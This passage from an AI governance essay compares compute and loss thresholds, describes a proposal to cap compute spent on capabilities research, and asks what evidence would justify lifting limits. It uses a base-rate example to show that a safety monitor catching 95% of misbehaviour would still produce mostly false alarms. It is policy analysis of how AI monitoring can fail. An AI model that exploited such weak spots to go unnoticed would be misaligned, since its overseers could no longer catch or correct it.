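A compute threshold is easier to enforce, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and a regulator can check that figure against the hardware. But a fixed threshold gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, after about two years a developer needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that once took 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's threshold, though not necessarily below Europe's. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

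*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research, which would move the rest to serving customers and safety work. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. This would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of larger models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies could move the compute back when the cap ends, so this approach also risks a sudden jump in capabilities.

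### What a milestone would have to specify

A limit meant to last until models are better understood needs a test for when to lift it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon.

Researchers could at least test Pachocki's example, a better monitor, by training models to misbehave in known ways and measuring how often the monitor detects it. But a high detection rate would not be enough. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks. In a million tasks, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 bad actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Companies would have to agree on acceptable rates of both false alarms and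 missed cases, preferably before any of them reached the limit and had a commercial reason to want an easy test.
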